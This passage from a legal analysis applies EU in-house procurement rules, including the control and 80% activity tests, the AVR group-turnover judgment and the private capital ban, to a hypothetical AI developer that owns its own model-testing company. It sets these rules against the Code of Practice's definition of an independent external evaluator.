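Critics of in-house companies doubt that a municipality with a handful of shares controls the company. Finland has responded by requiring a minimum stake. Finlex's *Laki julkisista hankinnoista ja käyttöoikeussopimuksista annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026) entered into force on 18 June 2026. From 1 July 2027, a public body may use an in-house limited company without a tender only if it directly owns at least 10% of it. At most ten owners of a company can meet this requirement, so large municipal consortia will have to restructure or lose the exemption for some of their members.

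The rule does not apply until July 2029 to companies that mainly provide certain essential health services. It does not apply at all to companies with a turnover of up to €1 million that exist solely to provide a narrow statutory service. Public bodies that fall short of 10% must normally end their existing contracts by 30 June 2027. They can continue until 30 June 2030 if termination would have unreasonable consequences or carry major financial risks, but they had to notify the State Treasury by the end of September 2026.

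Nearly 500 public bodies did so, according to Demokraatti's *KT* (2026). Their contracts involve more than 100 companies and are worth €2.1 billion, and over half of the notices concern IT services. KT, which represents municipal and regional employers, argues that the open market often has no affordable or reliable alternative and that small municipalities lack the expertise to run good tenders. It wants the next government to prepare the reform again, and says the proposed EU regulation is going in a different direction and may override the Finnish rule. That would probably not happen before the rule takes effect, since the regulation would apply only two years after it enters into force.

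The notices show how many public bodies depend on companies in which they own very little, though this does not mean that these owners lack influence. Shareholdings are a crude measure of control, because Brixen failed the control test with 100% and the Court has been open to an owner with 0.25% passing it. But they are much easier to check than the balance of power on a board.

D would meet the 10% rule for T but apparently not for U, because the act requires a direct holding and D owns U only through T. A Finnish city in D's position could give the whole job to T, which could then pass the hacking tests to its subsidiary U.

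### Contracts with a parent or a sister company

The case law dealt with owners that bought from their companies. In 2011 it was still unclear whether a controlled company could buy without a tender from its owner, or from another company with the same owner. European Commission staff thought the in-house reasoning also applied to purchases from the owner, because of "the lack of two entities with independent wills". They were more doubtful about purchases between sister companies, since neither controls the other.

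Article 12(2) now lets a controlled company award contracts without a tender to its controlling authority or to another company under the same authority, as long as the supplier has no private shareholders except those the narrow exception permits. The rule matters only if the buying company is itself a contracting authority, because otherwise it would have no duty to tender. Finland's act extends this exemption only to companies under the sole control of one public body.

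If the same rules applied to D's group, T could buy computing power from D, or from a data-centre company that D owned, without seeking other bids. A municipal bus company could reasonably rent its depot from the city in the same way. But T would then test D's model on D's machines, and D might see what T was trying and how far it had got.

### What D would need to control

Suppose again that D were a city and had to prove that it controlled T. It would need influence over both T's strategic objectives and its significant decisions. Strategic objectives would include which risks T studies, whether it works for other developers and whether it expands into new lines of business. Significant decisions would presumably include T's annual budget, the choice of its chief executive, the testing plan for an important model and the release of major findings.

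The right to appoint directors would help D meet the control test, but *Parking Brixen* suggests that it would not be enough. D could put its own executives on the board, as the municipalities did at Brutélé, or list in T's statutes the decisions that need D's consent. D should approve T's budget in advance, since a shareholder that sees only the year-end accounts has little say in how T spends its money.

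D would not have to approve every test, because the Court requires control that is similar to a city's control of its departments but need not be identical. T's staff could choose their own prompts and decide how to score the answers. But D should be able to tell T to add a test for biological weapons, drop a test D considers pointless, or finish within three weeks to meet a launch date.

Control over publication is the most sensitive of these powers. A report that D's flagship model can help someone make a nerve agent might stop D from launching it, so the decision to publish would surely be significant. T might still count as in-house even if it had a right to publish over D's objections, provided D controlled nearly everything else. But D's case would be weaker, and D would bear the burden of proof.

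The test depends on what power the owner has, whether or not the owner uses it. A developer that has never changed a word of its tester's reports, and has promised it never will, still has the power to change them if it can withdraw that promise at any time.

### Why an in-house tester cannot be an independent one

The Code of Practice, by contrast, defines "independent external" to exclude any evaluator with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Most of the steps D would take to establish control over T would create at least one of these kinds of dependence.

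| Arrangement | Under the control test | Under the Code's definition |
|---|---|---|
| D's executives sit on T's board | Strong evidence of control | Management dependence |
| D approves T's budget in advance | Evidence of control | Financial and management dependence |
| D can change T's test plans | Evidence of control | Operational dependence |
| D decides what T may publish | Evidence of control | Management dependence, and probably operational |
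| T borrows D's staff and computers | Little direct relevance | Operational dependence |

The control test corresponds most closely to management dependence. When an owner has decisive influence over a company's objectives and decisions, it is hard to imagine that the company's management would not depend on the owner.

Operational dependence is harder to define. Every outside evaluator needs access to the model, and the Code obliges the developer to supply that access along with adequate computing power. Dependence must therefore mean more than needing the developer's cooperation, or no evaluator could be independent. An evaluator might sensibly count as operationally dependent if the developer can use what it supplies to steer the test. An evaluator with guaranteed access for 20 business days would then be operationally independent, but one whose access the developer could cut off after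 an awkward result would not.

Financial dependence overlaps only partly with control. T could depend on D's money while T's own managers make all the decisions. In procurement law, money matters mainly under the activity test.

European Commission staff called Teckal's control test "organisational dependence" and its activity test "economic dependence", terms similar to the Code's. If D produced T's statutes and board minutes to show that T was in-house, the AI Office could use the same documents to reject T as an independent external evaluator.

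A company can fail both the control test and the Code's independence test, though none can pass both. Stadtwerke Brixen had too much freedom to count as in-house, but it would not have been independent of the town either, because the town owned all of it and could appoint most of its board. An owner with only ordinary shareholder rights has too little power to meet the control test, but too much for the company to count as independent under the Code.

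### Whether a firewall would help

D might reply that it could keep T in the group and still protect its judgement. Much depends on how far the protection goes.

A modest firewall would cover only the findings. T's staff would decide what a test had shown, and nobody at D could alter their conclusions. This is probably compatible with control, since a city laboratory remains part of the city even if no official may change the chemists' readings. Some product laws already require this kind of separation for manufacturers' own test bodies. The firewall would also be useful, because it would stop the crudest form of interference. But D would still finance T, appoint its managers and choose what it tested, so T would not be independent as the Code defines it. D could also avoid bad findings by not ordering the tests most likely to produce them.

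A stronger firewall would give T a board of outsiders, a guaranteed budget for several years, and the right to plan its own tests and publish the results, while D kept the shares. *Parking Brixen* suggests that T would then be too autonomous to count as in-house. But Stadtwerke Brixen was also expanding into new markets and about to admit other shareholders. D could argue that T was doing neither, and that its board's independence covered only the honest testing of D's models.

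*Carbotermo* is harder for D to distinguish, because there the Court relied on the boards' wide powers, the town's lack of any special rights and the holding company between the town and the contractor. D owns T directly, so only the first two points would count against it, but T would probably still lose its in-house status.

T would not necessarily become independent in return. As the sole shareholder, D could normally rewrite T's statutes, replace the directors or close the company, and T's staff would know this. D could remove the threat by handing its shares to a foundation and giving T an endowment large enough that T did not need D's business. T might then satisfy the Code, but it would no longer be an affiliated evaluator.

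Losing in-house status would have no legal consequences for D, since a private developer can choose its testers without a tender. D therefore has no procurement reason to limit T's autonomy. But if a public developer such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center gave its testing company an autonomous board, it would probably have to put the €300,000 contract for testing an ALIA model out to tender, and its own company might lose.

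## The activity test: who provides the tester's revenue

A company that follows its owner's every instruction can still lose the in-house exemption if 20% or more of its work comes from anyone else. This limit protects competitors. A city's waste company that also collects rubbish from shops and factories can offer them a price that a private firm cannot match, because its contract with the city already pays for the lorries and the depot. Similarly, if D's fees covered T's staff and computers, T could sell evaluations to other developers for less than an independent evaluator needs to charge.

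### From an "essential part" to 80%

In *Teckal*, the Court of Justice did not specify how much of a company's work for its owner would count as the "essential part" of its activities. In *Carbotermo*, an Italian court asked whether it could apply an 80% threshold from the rules for utility groups. The Court of Justice refused because the threshold belonged to a special exception in another directive. It held instead that the company must work principally for its owner and that any other activities must be marginal. National judges had to weigh the nature of the work as well as the amount.

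The Court also explained that revenue counts as coming from work for the owner if the company earns it by carrying out the owner's decisions, no matter who pays. Passengers' fares on a municipal bus line therefore count as revenue from work for the city. If several authorities control the company together, its work for all of them counts.

This could help T. If D instructed T to test the applications that D's business customers build on its models, the fees would count towards D's share even if the customers paid them. The fee for testing a rival's model would not count if T had found that work itself.

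In *Undis Servizi* (2016), the Italian town of Sulmona gave its waste contract without a tender to Cogesa, a company it owned together with other municipalities. The regional government had also ordered Cogesa to process waste from municipalities that held no shares in it. The Court counted this as work for outsiders, even though a public authority had imposed it. By the same reasoning, if a regulator ordered T to test a rival developer's model, the fee would count as revenue from outsiders.

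The legislators had by then adopted the 80% figure that the Court had declined to borrow, although *Undis Servizi* still turned on the older wording. Article 12(5) of the 2014 directive sets out how to measure the share, normally by turnover:

**Share = average yearly turnover from entrusted tasks ÷ average yearly total turnover**

Both averages cover the three years before the contract award, so dividing the three-year totals gives the same result. The share must be higher than 80%, so a company at exactly 80% fails. The authority may use another suitable measure of activity, such as costs.

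A new company has no three-year record, and a recent reorganisation can make an old record irrelevant. In either case, it is enough to show that the measurement is credible, particularly with business projections. D could therefore give T a contract a month after founding it, as long as T had a believable plan to work almost entirely for D.

How D pays T may matter too. Bird & Bird's *Grants do not fall within the meaning of 'active-related value'* reports a German decision that left institutional and project funding out of the calculation. If D gave T a yearly grant instead of paying for each evaluation, T might have little turnover to count, so D might do better to measure T's activity by T's costs.

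### The AVR judgment

Article 12(5) does not specify whose turnover to count when the company has subsidiaries. The Court of Justice answered that question on 15 January 2026 in case C-692/23, *AVR-Afvalverwerking*.

AVR, a commercial company, processed the household waste of three Dutch municipalities, Barendrecht, Albrandswaard and Ridderkerk, until the end of 2019. The municipalities had set up their own waste company, BAR, in 2015, according to Taylor Wessing's *The in-house exception in 2026* (2026). In 2019 they decided to replace AVR with a chain of publicly owned companies. BAR gave the work to Irado, which other municipalities had founded, and Irado passed the processing on to Afvalsturing Friesland (AF). Municipalities in the province of Friesland had founded AF in 1995, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and others from outside the province joined later.

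The companies did not hold a tender for either contract. Irado had owned shares in AF since 2017, but BAR completed the chain by buying shares in Irado only on 31 December 2019, eleven days after signing its contract with Irado, according to Taylor Wessing's *Quasi inclusion and the supervisory criterion on the rocks* (2025).

AVR asked a court in The Hague to annul both contracts and order a tender. AF was a non-profit processor, but it was also the parent of a group, and some of its subsidiaries did work unrelated to the municipalities' tasks. As Várhomoki-Molnár (2026) recounts in *Az Európai Unió Bíróságának C-692/23. AVR-Afvalverwerking ügyben hozott ítélete*, AVR argued that only the whole group's turnover reflected economic reality. The defendants replied that Article 12 refers to the activities of the legal person that receives the contract, so only AF's own turnover should count.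 This mattered because the share on the group's consolidated accounts was below 80%, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Advocate General Clarifies the Application of the 'In-House' Procurement Exemption*. AVR lost at first instance, and the appeal court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court agreed with AVR and held that when the controlled company is the parent of a group, the turnover of the other companies in that group counts too. It found nothing in the wording of Article 12 that limited the calculation to a single legal person. It also reasoned that the ban on private capital, which is meant to stop private firms from gaining an undue advantage over competitors, showed that the legislators wanted authorities to consider the wider economic context. The 80% figure had not removed the older duty to look at all the circumstances, which *Undis Servizi* had restated.

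The judges were also concerned that companies could avoid the test. If only the parent's turnover counted, a company could artificially split up its activities and move its market business into subsidiaries. The parent would then pass the test while the group competed as before. The subsidiaries might also benefit indirectly from contracts the parent had received without competition.

In *The group's total turnover determines whether the in-house exemption applies*, the Swedish law firm Lindahl finds this reasoning hard to follow. It argues that competition should hardly suffer if only the parent receives untendered work and the subsidiary has to compete for its own. That would be convincing if the two companies shared nothing, but a parent can lend its subsidiary money, staff and equipment. T could easily let U use software that D's fees had paid for, so the Court's worry about indirect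 benefits seems justified, at least for testers.

A parent that must prepare consolidated accounts can take the group's turnover from those accounts. The Court did not decide whether competition law's concept of an undertaking might matter in other cases. Advocate General Rantos had proposed using that concept as a fallback for groups that the accounting rules do not cover.

Rantos had also considered a landfill that AF operated, where outsiders paid to leave their waste. He thought those payments counted as revenue from the municipalities' tasks if the municipalities had entrusted AF with running the site, even though it competed with private operators. The Dutch judges had raised this point only in case AF's own turnover alone was relevant, according to the official notice of the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rechtssache C-692/23, AVR-Afvalverwerking* (2024). The Court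 therefore did not need to rule on it, but his answer fits what the Court had held about paying users in *Carbotermo*.

AF asked the Court to limit the ruling's effect in time, arguing that it could not have foreseen this interpretation. The Court refused because AF had not shown that the conditions for such a limit, good faith and a risk of serious disruption, were met. The ruling therefore also applies to contracts that authorities signed before January 2026.

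### The calculation for T and U

T owns U, so it is the parent of a small group, as AF was. Suppose T earned €24 million in the three years before D's contract, €21 million of it from D, and U earned another €4 million from outside customers. U also did hacking tests on D's models, but D paid T for those, so the money is already in the €21 million. Consolidated accounts leave out what T then paid U, so that the money isn't counted twice.

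| Turnover counted | From D | From others | Total | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T alone | €21 million | €3 million | €24 million | 87.5% |
| T and U | €21 million | €7 million | €28 million | 75% |

Before the AVR judgment, D could have argued that T passed with 87.5%. Now T fails, although its own work is exactly the same.

A group passes only if it earns more than four times as much from its owner's tasks as from everything else. With €7 million of outside revenue, T and U would need more than €28 million from D. D could bring them above that threshold by increasing the testing it orders by just over a third.

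But D could also pay just over a third more for the same tests, and T would then pass without giving up any outside customers. The higher price would cost D little, since D owns T and the money would stay in the group. Measuring activity by cost would make this harder, because T's staff would still spend as many hours as before on outside work.

D could also change the result by assigning the work itself. If U earned its €4 million from D's business customers for testing their applications, and D had entrusted U with that testing, the revenue would count towards D's share. The group would then reach €25 million out of €28 million, or 89%, even though the same customers paid the same fees.

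### Sister companies and new parents

If D instead held the shares in both T and U directly, T would no longer be U's parent. Lawyers disagree about whether U's turnover would still count.

Rantos thought that a subsidiary which controls no other company in its group should count only its own turnover, and Várhomoki-Molnár agrees. T would then pass again with 87.5%. In its *Newsletter Vergabe* (2026), the German law firm GGSC more cautiously reads the judgment as applying "at least" where the company that receives the contract is a parent. FEAD, the private waste companies' association, whose members would gain from a wide reading, emphasises that the test extends to activities more broadly linked to the controlled company.

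The most detailed discussion is in Avfall Sverige's *Kommentar till EU-domstolens dom C-292/23 AVR* (2026), a memo that two Lindahl lawyers wrote for the Swedish waste management association. They consider a group much like AF's, in which the parent works only for a municipality and its subsidiary sells on the market. The group then adds a new holding company at the top, so that the old parent and its subsidiary become sister companies. Read literally, the judgment would let the municipality keep buying from the old parent without a tender. The lawyers doubt that a court would accept this, because the Court of Justice had warned against such artificial structures.

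The memo also describes a problem with the widest reading. Many Swedish municipalities hold all their companies through a single holding company, so a housing or energy company may be a sister of the waste company. If the revenue of every company in the group counted, the exemption would almost never apply, since most of these groups do some business with outsiders. The memo calls that result unreasonable but does not rule it out, and it advises municipalities to be careful about major restructuring until the law is clearer. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) has also referred a question on the activity test to the Court of Justice, in its *Begäran om förhandsavgörande enligt artikel 267 i EUF-fördraget*.

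The widest reading would give an absurd result for D. A city is not normally part of its companies' consolidated accounts, so its payments to them appear there as revenue. But D is the parent of its group, so the €21 million it paid T would drop out of the group's consolidated accounts as an internal transfer. Only sales to outsiders would remain, most of them D's own. T's share of work for D would be zero, even if T had never worked for anyone else. For a private developer, the calculation makes sense only if it starts with T and leaves D out.

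This could matter if the EU adopts the group turnover rule in the Commission's leaked draft. That rule was written with cities in mind, and anyone applying it to a private group would first have to decide which entities belong to the group.

### The opposite rule for auditors

In auditing, earning a large share of income from one client is a warning sign, because it gives the auditor a strong reason to keep that client happy.

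Article 4 of the EU's Audit Regulation (No 537/2014) addresses reliance on one client's fees among auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. If one such client provides more than 15% of an auditor's total fees in each of three consecutive years, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss with it the threats to the auditor's independence and the safeguards against them. The committee must also consider whether another auditor should review the work before the audit report comes out. If the share stays above 15%, the committee must decide whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

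T's 87.5% is almost six times the 15% threshold at which an auditor would have to raise the matter. With U included, the group's 75% is too low for the in-house exemption but still five times the audit threshold. Any tester that gets between 15% and 80% of its revenue from one developer has too much outside revenue to count as in-house but not enough to satisfy an auditor's standard.

The two rules also count money differently. If D's customers paid U for tests that D had assigned, procurement law would count the revenue as part of D's task. The audit rule covers fees received from the client, so it would treat the same money as coming from someone else. U would then look more independent than it was, because D could end those fees by withdrawing the task.

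The 15% figure would be hard to apply directly to AI evaluators. An auditor whose clients pay equal fees needs at least seven to stay below it, and the Code's safety chapter probably covers only 5 to 15 providers. An evaluator funded only by their fees might therefore have to work for all of them. Most specialised evaluators would probably exceed the limit unless they also received money from governments or foundations.

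The audit procedure might be more useful than its 15% threshold. The Code does not give a percentage at which financial dependence begins. The AI Office could ask evaluators to disclose the share of their revenue that came from each developer, and to explain their safeguards if the share was high. It would not have to disqualify every evaluator above 15%.

Even if D provided only a small share of T's revenue, T would not be independent, because D could still replace its managers. EU law largely prevents this problem in auditing by requiring qualified auditors or audit firms to hold a majority of the voting rights in an audit firm, so a bank cannot simply buy the firm that audits it. AI developers face no such restriction, and one of them has already agreed to buy a testing company.

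### OpenAI and Promptfoo

In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, a 23-person company whose tools test AI applications by attacking them with hostile inputs, scanning for vulnerabilities and measuring performance. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by the company's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reports that more than 350,000 developers have used the software, including 130,000 each month, and that its users include teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

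Promptfoo mostly helps companies test what they build on top of AI models, whereas T tests whether a new model is dangerous before its release. But after the purchase, OpenAI would own a tester with many outside customers, so both rules can be applied to Promptfoo.

The founders promised to keep serving those customers and supporting "a diverse range of providers and models", so a bank could still use Promptfoo to test a chatbot built on a rival's model. The rival need not pay for this, but the bank might, and the bank's money would count as outside revenue.

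The announcement gives no revenue figures, but OpenAI's share of Promptfoo's income was presumably small, since Promptfoo had so many other users. If that share stayed below 15%, OpenAI's fees would fall below the audit threshold even though OpenAI would still own Promptfoo. Promptfoo would clearly fail the activity test. For it to pass while keeping its outside business, OpenAI would have to pay it more than four times as much as all its other customers together.

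If Promptfoo instead gave up its customers and worked only for OpenAI, it would pass the activity test with 100%. It would also depend on one client for all its income, which is the situation the audit rule is meant to reveal. Other companies would lose a supplier, or at least have to maintain the open-source version themselves.

OpenAI might also absorb the team. The founders say they will build Promptfoo's core technology into OpenAI's models and infrastructure. If the staff became OpenAI employees and no separate company remained, they would be an internal unit and the activity test would not apply.

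If Promptfoo remained a separate company, its past turnover would be a poor guide to its future work. Its founders started it only in 2024, so it did not have three years of accounts at the time of the agreement, and the acquisition may change what it does. Under Article 12(5), a public owner in OpenAI's position could instead rely on credible business projections. But a public promise to keep serving outside customers would be evidence against any projection that almost all the work would go to the owner.

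Turnover could also greatly understate Promptfoo's work for outsiders, because its open-source software is free. If OpenAI became its only paying customer while thousands of developers kept using the free tools, the turnover measure would count all of Promptfoo's work as being for its owner. If activity were measured by cost instead, the time its engineers spent maintaining those tools for everyone else might bring the owner's share below 80%.

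## Private ownership and the exemption for utility groups

An in-house company may not take on private shareholders, however small their stake. This condition is awkward for D, because private investors own D itself. D's best answer is that another part of procurement law lets privately owned utility groups give work to their own companies without a tender.

### Stadt Halle and the private capital ban

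The ban goes back to a dispute over waste disposal in eastern Germany. The city of Halle asked the company RPL Lochau to design a plant for the city's residual waste and began negotiating a disposal contract with it, without inviting other offers for either. Another company, TREA Leuna, wanted the work and objected, according to the Court of Justice's *Arrêt de la Cour dans l'affaire C-26/03* (2005). Halle held 75.1% of RPL Lochau through its municipal utility company, and a private company held the other 24.9%.

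The city of Halle had a good deal of power over RPL Lochau. The shareholders took most decisions by simple majority but needed 75% for some, including the appointment of the two directors. Halle held 75.1%, so it could make those decisions alone. According to the Advocate General's opinion, reproduced by the Dutch legal publisher Sdu, managers had to report to the shareholders every month and get their approval for large investments and loans.

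In *Stadt Halle and RPL Recyclingpark Lochau GmbH v Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (2005), the Court of Justice ruled against the city. It held that an authority must always follow the procurement procedures when it awards a contract to a company it owns jointly with a private firm, even if the authority has the majority. The Court reasoned that a city runs its own departments in the public interest, whereas private capital "follows considerations proper to private interests". It added that an untendered contract would give the private co-owner an advantage over its competitors.

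The point about competitors is more convincing for very small stakes. A firm with 1% of the shares can hardly change a company's aims, but it still gets 1% of the profit from a contract that its rivals could not bid for. The municipalities' association CEMR criticised the ruling for putting the market ahead of local democracy. The rule is blunt, since it shuts out harmless investors along with powerful ones. But it saves judges from measuring each investor's influence, which the cases on the control test show is difficult.

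Article 12(1)(c) of the 2014 directive now contains the ban, with one exception for certain holdings that national law requires. The legislators had in mind public bodies with compulsory membership, such as a water association that local factories must join by law. An investor that chooses to buy shares cannot use the exception.

An in-house company can still borrow from private lenders. In their 2011 working paper, European Commission staff distinguished standard loans, which do not affect in-house status, from share purchases, which end it even if the investor contributes only money. They did not regard a loan as standard if the company could repay it in shares. Technology start-ups often raise their first money through such loans, so a public developer that founded a testing company would have to avoid them.

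### When private investors arrive later

A town could try to get round the ban by awarding the contract first and selling the shares afterwards. Mödling in Austria did this in 1999. It founded a waste company in June and gave it an exclusive contract of unlimited duration on 15 September. On 13 October it transferred 49% of the shares to Saubermacher, a private waste firm. The company started work only in December. By then each owner could appoint one of the two managing directors, who had to sign together.

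Austria argued that the town of Mödling had owned the whole company on the day of the contract. The Court accepted that the date of the award is normally decisive. But in its 2005 judgment, which Gjørtler reprints in *Public Procurement*, it treated the founding, the contract and the sale as one "artificial construction" and found that the town should have held a tender.

In the 2009 *Sea* case, municipalities owned all of Setco, the company that collected Ponte Nossa's waste, but its articles allowed private parties to buy shares, as the Belgian legal site Lexgo notes. According to European Commission staff, such a possibility matters only if there is a real prospect of private shareholders in the short term when the authority awards the contract. But if a private investor buys shares while a contract awarded without a tender is still running, a fundamental condition of the award has changed,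 and the authority must hold a tender.

Suppose the Barcelona Supercomputing Center gave its own testing company a five-year contract, and after two years a chip maker bought 10% of the company. The centre would then have to put the testing out to tender, even if the chip maker had no say in how the company ran its tests.

It is less clear whether an in-house company must also keep meeting the control and activity tests throughout a contract. Al-Tabbaa (2016), in *The Ex Ante and Ex Post Application of the Teckal Criteria*, argues that it should not have to, mainly for legal certainty. This argument has some merit, because a company could fall below the 80% activity threshold unintentionally after one good year of outside sales, but it would not acquire a new shareholder by accident.

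A later Italian case concerned a complete takeover. In 2005, the municipality of Lerici awarded its waste contract through 2028 without a tender to ACAM, a company it owned with other municipalities. In 2017, ACAM held a public competition for a business partner. The listed company IREN won and acquired the municipalities' shares, according to the law firm De Bandt.

In *Comune di Lerici contro Provincia di La Spezia* (2022), the Court of Justice held that IREN's group could not automatically continue the contract. The directive allows a new company to take over a contract after a merger or acquisition only if the authority originally awarded that contract through a proper procurement procedure. Lerici had awarded the waste contract without a competition, and the competition IREN won twelve years later was to become ACAM's partner.

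Private owners can nevertheless keep such contracts for decades if nobody challenges them in time. Between 1996 and 1998, Germany gave a state-owned company 280 concessions, without a tender, to run motorway service areas for up to 40 years. It then privatised the company. When the state later extended the concessions to cover charging stations for electric cars, again without a tender, the charging company Fastned went to court.

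The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-452/23* (2025) held that the loss of in-house status did not rule out such an extension. A concession, including one first awarded in-house, can change without a new tender if unforeseeable circumstances make the change necessary. National courts need not re-examine the original award once the period for challenging it has expired.

Fastned still won in March 2026, when the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf found that the extension had not been necessary because the filling stations could have kept operating without chargers. Germany's motorway company must now hold a tender if it wants more chargers at these sites, according to electrive's *Düsseldorf court rules charging infrastructure at German motorway service areas must be tendered* (2026).

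A public developer that sold its testing company could run into this problem much sooner than a motorway operator, because new kinds of model need new kinds of test. An old contract for testing chatbots might not cover models that control robots.

### D's investors and T's share register

T has only one shareholder, D, and there are two ways to apply the ban to it. If we treat D as the private company it is, private capital owns all of T, and T fails far more clearly than RPL Lochau did. But the analogy puts D in the place of the city, and the ban covers only direct private holdings in the controlled company. A recital of the 2014 directive confirms that private capital in the controlling authority does not matter, so on this reading T passes despite D's private investors.

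T would pass only formally. The legislators tolerated private capital in the controlling authority because they thought it did not harm competition between private firms. That authority would still be a contracting authority with procurement duties. D has no such duties, and its investors choose its board and expect a return. The more closely T follows D's instructions, as the control test requires, the more it serves those investors. The exemption exists so that public bodies can perform public tasks with their own resources, but D runs a private business.

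The ban could also have a perverse effect on how T pays its staff. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. If T's testers received shares in T, they would be private shareholders and T would lose the exemption. If they received shares in D instead, T could keep it, as long as D counted as the authority. But shares in D are the greater safety concern, because the testers would lose money if their own findings delayed D's model.

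Or suppose an insurer that covers D's customers against harm from D's models wants to buy a quarter of T to make sure the tests are strict. Under *Stadt Halle*, that stake would end the exemption, though it might well make T a better tester.

### Nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

Some developers could reply that ordinary investors do not control them. OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, since October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors and can remove them. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI also agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that the directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

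Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's investors include Amazon and Google. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The ban on private capital applies even when the private owners have charitable aims. In *Centro Hospitalar de Setúbal* (C-574/12, 2014), a Portuguese public hospital had given its catering, without a tender, to a nonprofit association whose members included private charities as well as public bodies. The Court held that the hospital could not rely on the in-house exemption because the charities' aims, however valuable to society, were not the public-interest aims of a contracting authority. The OpenAI Foundation would be a private owner in this sense. Anthropic's trust would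 not help either, since under *Stadt Halle* private capital rules out the exemption even when someone else has the votes.

These structures could still weaken the conflict of interest behind the ban, because they partly separate those who provide the money from those who make the decisions. OpenAI's foundation can put safety first, but much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI Group, so it would also lose money if a test result held back a flagship model. Anthropic's trustees would not lose money, but they only elect directors, who must still weigh shareholders' financial interests.

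A tester owned by either company would probably face somewhat less pressure than T. It is hard to know how much less, because there appears to be no public case of the foundation or the trust stopping a release that management wanted.

### The exemption for utility groups

Articles 29 and 30 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/25/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Utilities Directive, exempt many contracts within corporate groups, even when those groups are privately owned.

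The directive covers water, energy, transport and postal services, as well as ports, airports and the extraction of oil and gas. In these sectors, the duty to tender binds public authorities, companies they dominate, and private companies with "special or exclusive rights". The state grants such rights when it reserves an activity for one or a few firms and so makes it substantially harder for others to take part. Rights it grants in an open procedure with objective criteria do not count.

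Suppose a city, without holding a competition, gives a private company the sole right to run its water network. The company's customers cannot switch supplier if it overpays a friend's firm for pipe repairs, so it must normally put a large repair contract out to tender. However, Article 29 lets it give the contract directly to an affiliated undertaking, usually a company in the same consolidated accounts. At least 80% of the affiliate's revenue from services, averaged over three years, must come from the water company or others in the group.

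| | In-house exemption (Article 12) | Utility groups (Article 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Contracting authorities | Public and private utilities under the directive |
| Link between buyer and supplier | Control similar to that over the buyer's own departments | Same group, usually shown by consolidated accounts |
| Work for the owner or group | More than 80% of all activities | At least 80% of turnover from services, or from supplies or works if the contract is for those |
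| Private shareholders in the supplier | Banned, with one narrow exception | Allowed |

The legislators almost certainly left the private capital ban out of Article 29 deliberately. Article 28 of the same directive, which repeats the ordinary in-house exemption for public authorities that run utilities, includes the ban. A ban in Article 29 would have made no sense for privately owned utilities, because it would have disqualified nearly all of their affiliates.

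According to the directive's recitals, groups get an exemption because many utilities consist of several specialised companies, and the legislators saw no need for a tender when one of these companies mainly serves the others. They added the turnover limit to stop affiliates from using their group contracts to distort competition in the wider market.

This leaves captive customers with less protection, since a monopoly could overpay its own affiliate and recover the money through its charges. The utility has to give the Commission the names of the companies, the value of the contracts and proof that the exemption applies, but only if the Commission asks.

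### Why Carbotermo kept the utilities rule separate

The competitors in *Carbotermo* wanted the Court to apply the utilities threshold to an ordinary town. That would very probably have won them the case, because by AGESP's own figures only 65.59% of its turnover came from the territory of Busto Arsizio, and much of that came from customers other than the town.

The European Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption for utilities to the town for several reasons. The exemption then covered only services, and the town was mainly buying fuel. It applied to joint ventures and consolidated groups, which operate differently from ordinary public authorities. It also depended on a system for notifying the Commission, and the judges had no legal basis for extending that system to other buyers. Finally, courts must interpret exceptions narrowly, and legislators had revised both sets of rules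 in 2004 without giving ordinary authorities a similar exception.

Some of these reasons are out of date, because the utilities exemption now also covers supplies and building works, and Article 12 has had its own 80% threshold since 2014. But the legislators took only that figure from the utilities exemption. They kept the control test for ordinary authorities and added the ban on private capital.

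The Court's point about corporate groups still holds. It helps D because D, unlike Busto Arsizio, is the parent of a group with consolidated accounts.

### How far the utilities model helps D

If Article 29 applied to AI developers, T would qualify on its own with its 87.5% share. U's turnover would count too if its hacking tests were "the same or similar services", which they probably are. If T's payments to U were again excluded, the combined share would then be 75%, and D would need to give T and U more work.

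The formula otherwise suits a private developer well. Sales within the group count in the affiliate's favour, so the calculation would include D's payments to T, even though D's consolidated accounts leave them out. Work for a parent or sister company also counts. If Google owned T, for example, T could test software for Waymo, the self-driving car company that also belongs to Alphabet, without reducing its share.

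Article 29 would also let D give T the kind of autonomy that could make it lose the exemption under the control test. D could even sell 40% of T's shares to other investors and keep the exemption, as long as T stayed in D's consolidated accounts. Under Article 12, that sale alone would end the exemption. The utilities model would therefore better suit a developer that wanted its tester to have some autonomy. T would still not be independent under the Code of Practice, because D would remain its majority owner.

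A testing company shared by several developers would fit less well. Article 30 exempts contracts between utilities and a joint venture they have formed, with no turnover limit, if the venture is set up for at least three years and its members commit to staying that long. But the venture must itself carry out a utility activity, such as running a gas network. By analogy, a joint venture between AI developers would qualify only if it built models itself rather than just testing its members' models.

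The larger difficulty is that private utilities need an exemption only because they must hold tenders, and they must hold tenders because the state has shielded them from competition. Under Article 34, a utility is not bound by the directive if it shows that its activity is directly exposed to competition on a market that others can freely enter. Developer D has no exclusive right to build AI models and competes with several other developers, so a utility in its position would not have to hold tenders.

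That might change if a government allowed only a few chosen companies to train the most powerful models. Those companies would have something like special rights, and legislators might make them hold tenders for testing. An exemption like Article 29 would then have a purpose. Licensing every developer that met published safety conditions would not create such rights, because it would not limit the number of competitors.

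Even so, Article 29 would do little for people whom an unsafe model might harm, because its turnover limit protects rival suppliers. A water company has good reason to want its affiliate to repair pipes properly, because it has to deal with any leaks. But if T tests a model badly, D may launch it sooner, while much of the harm could fall on people who have never dealt with either company.

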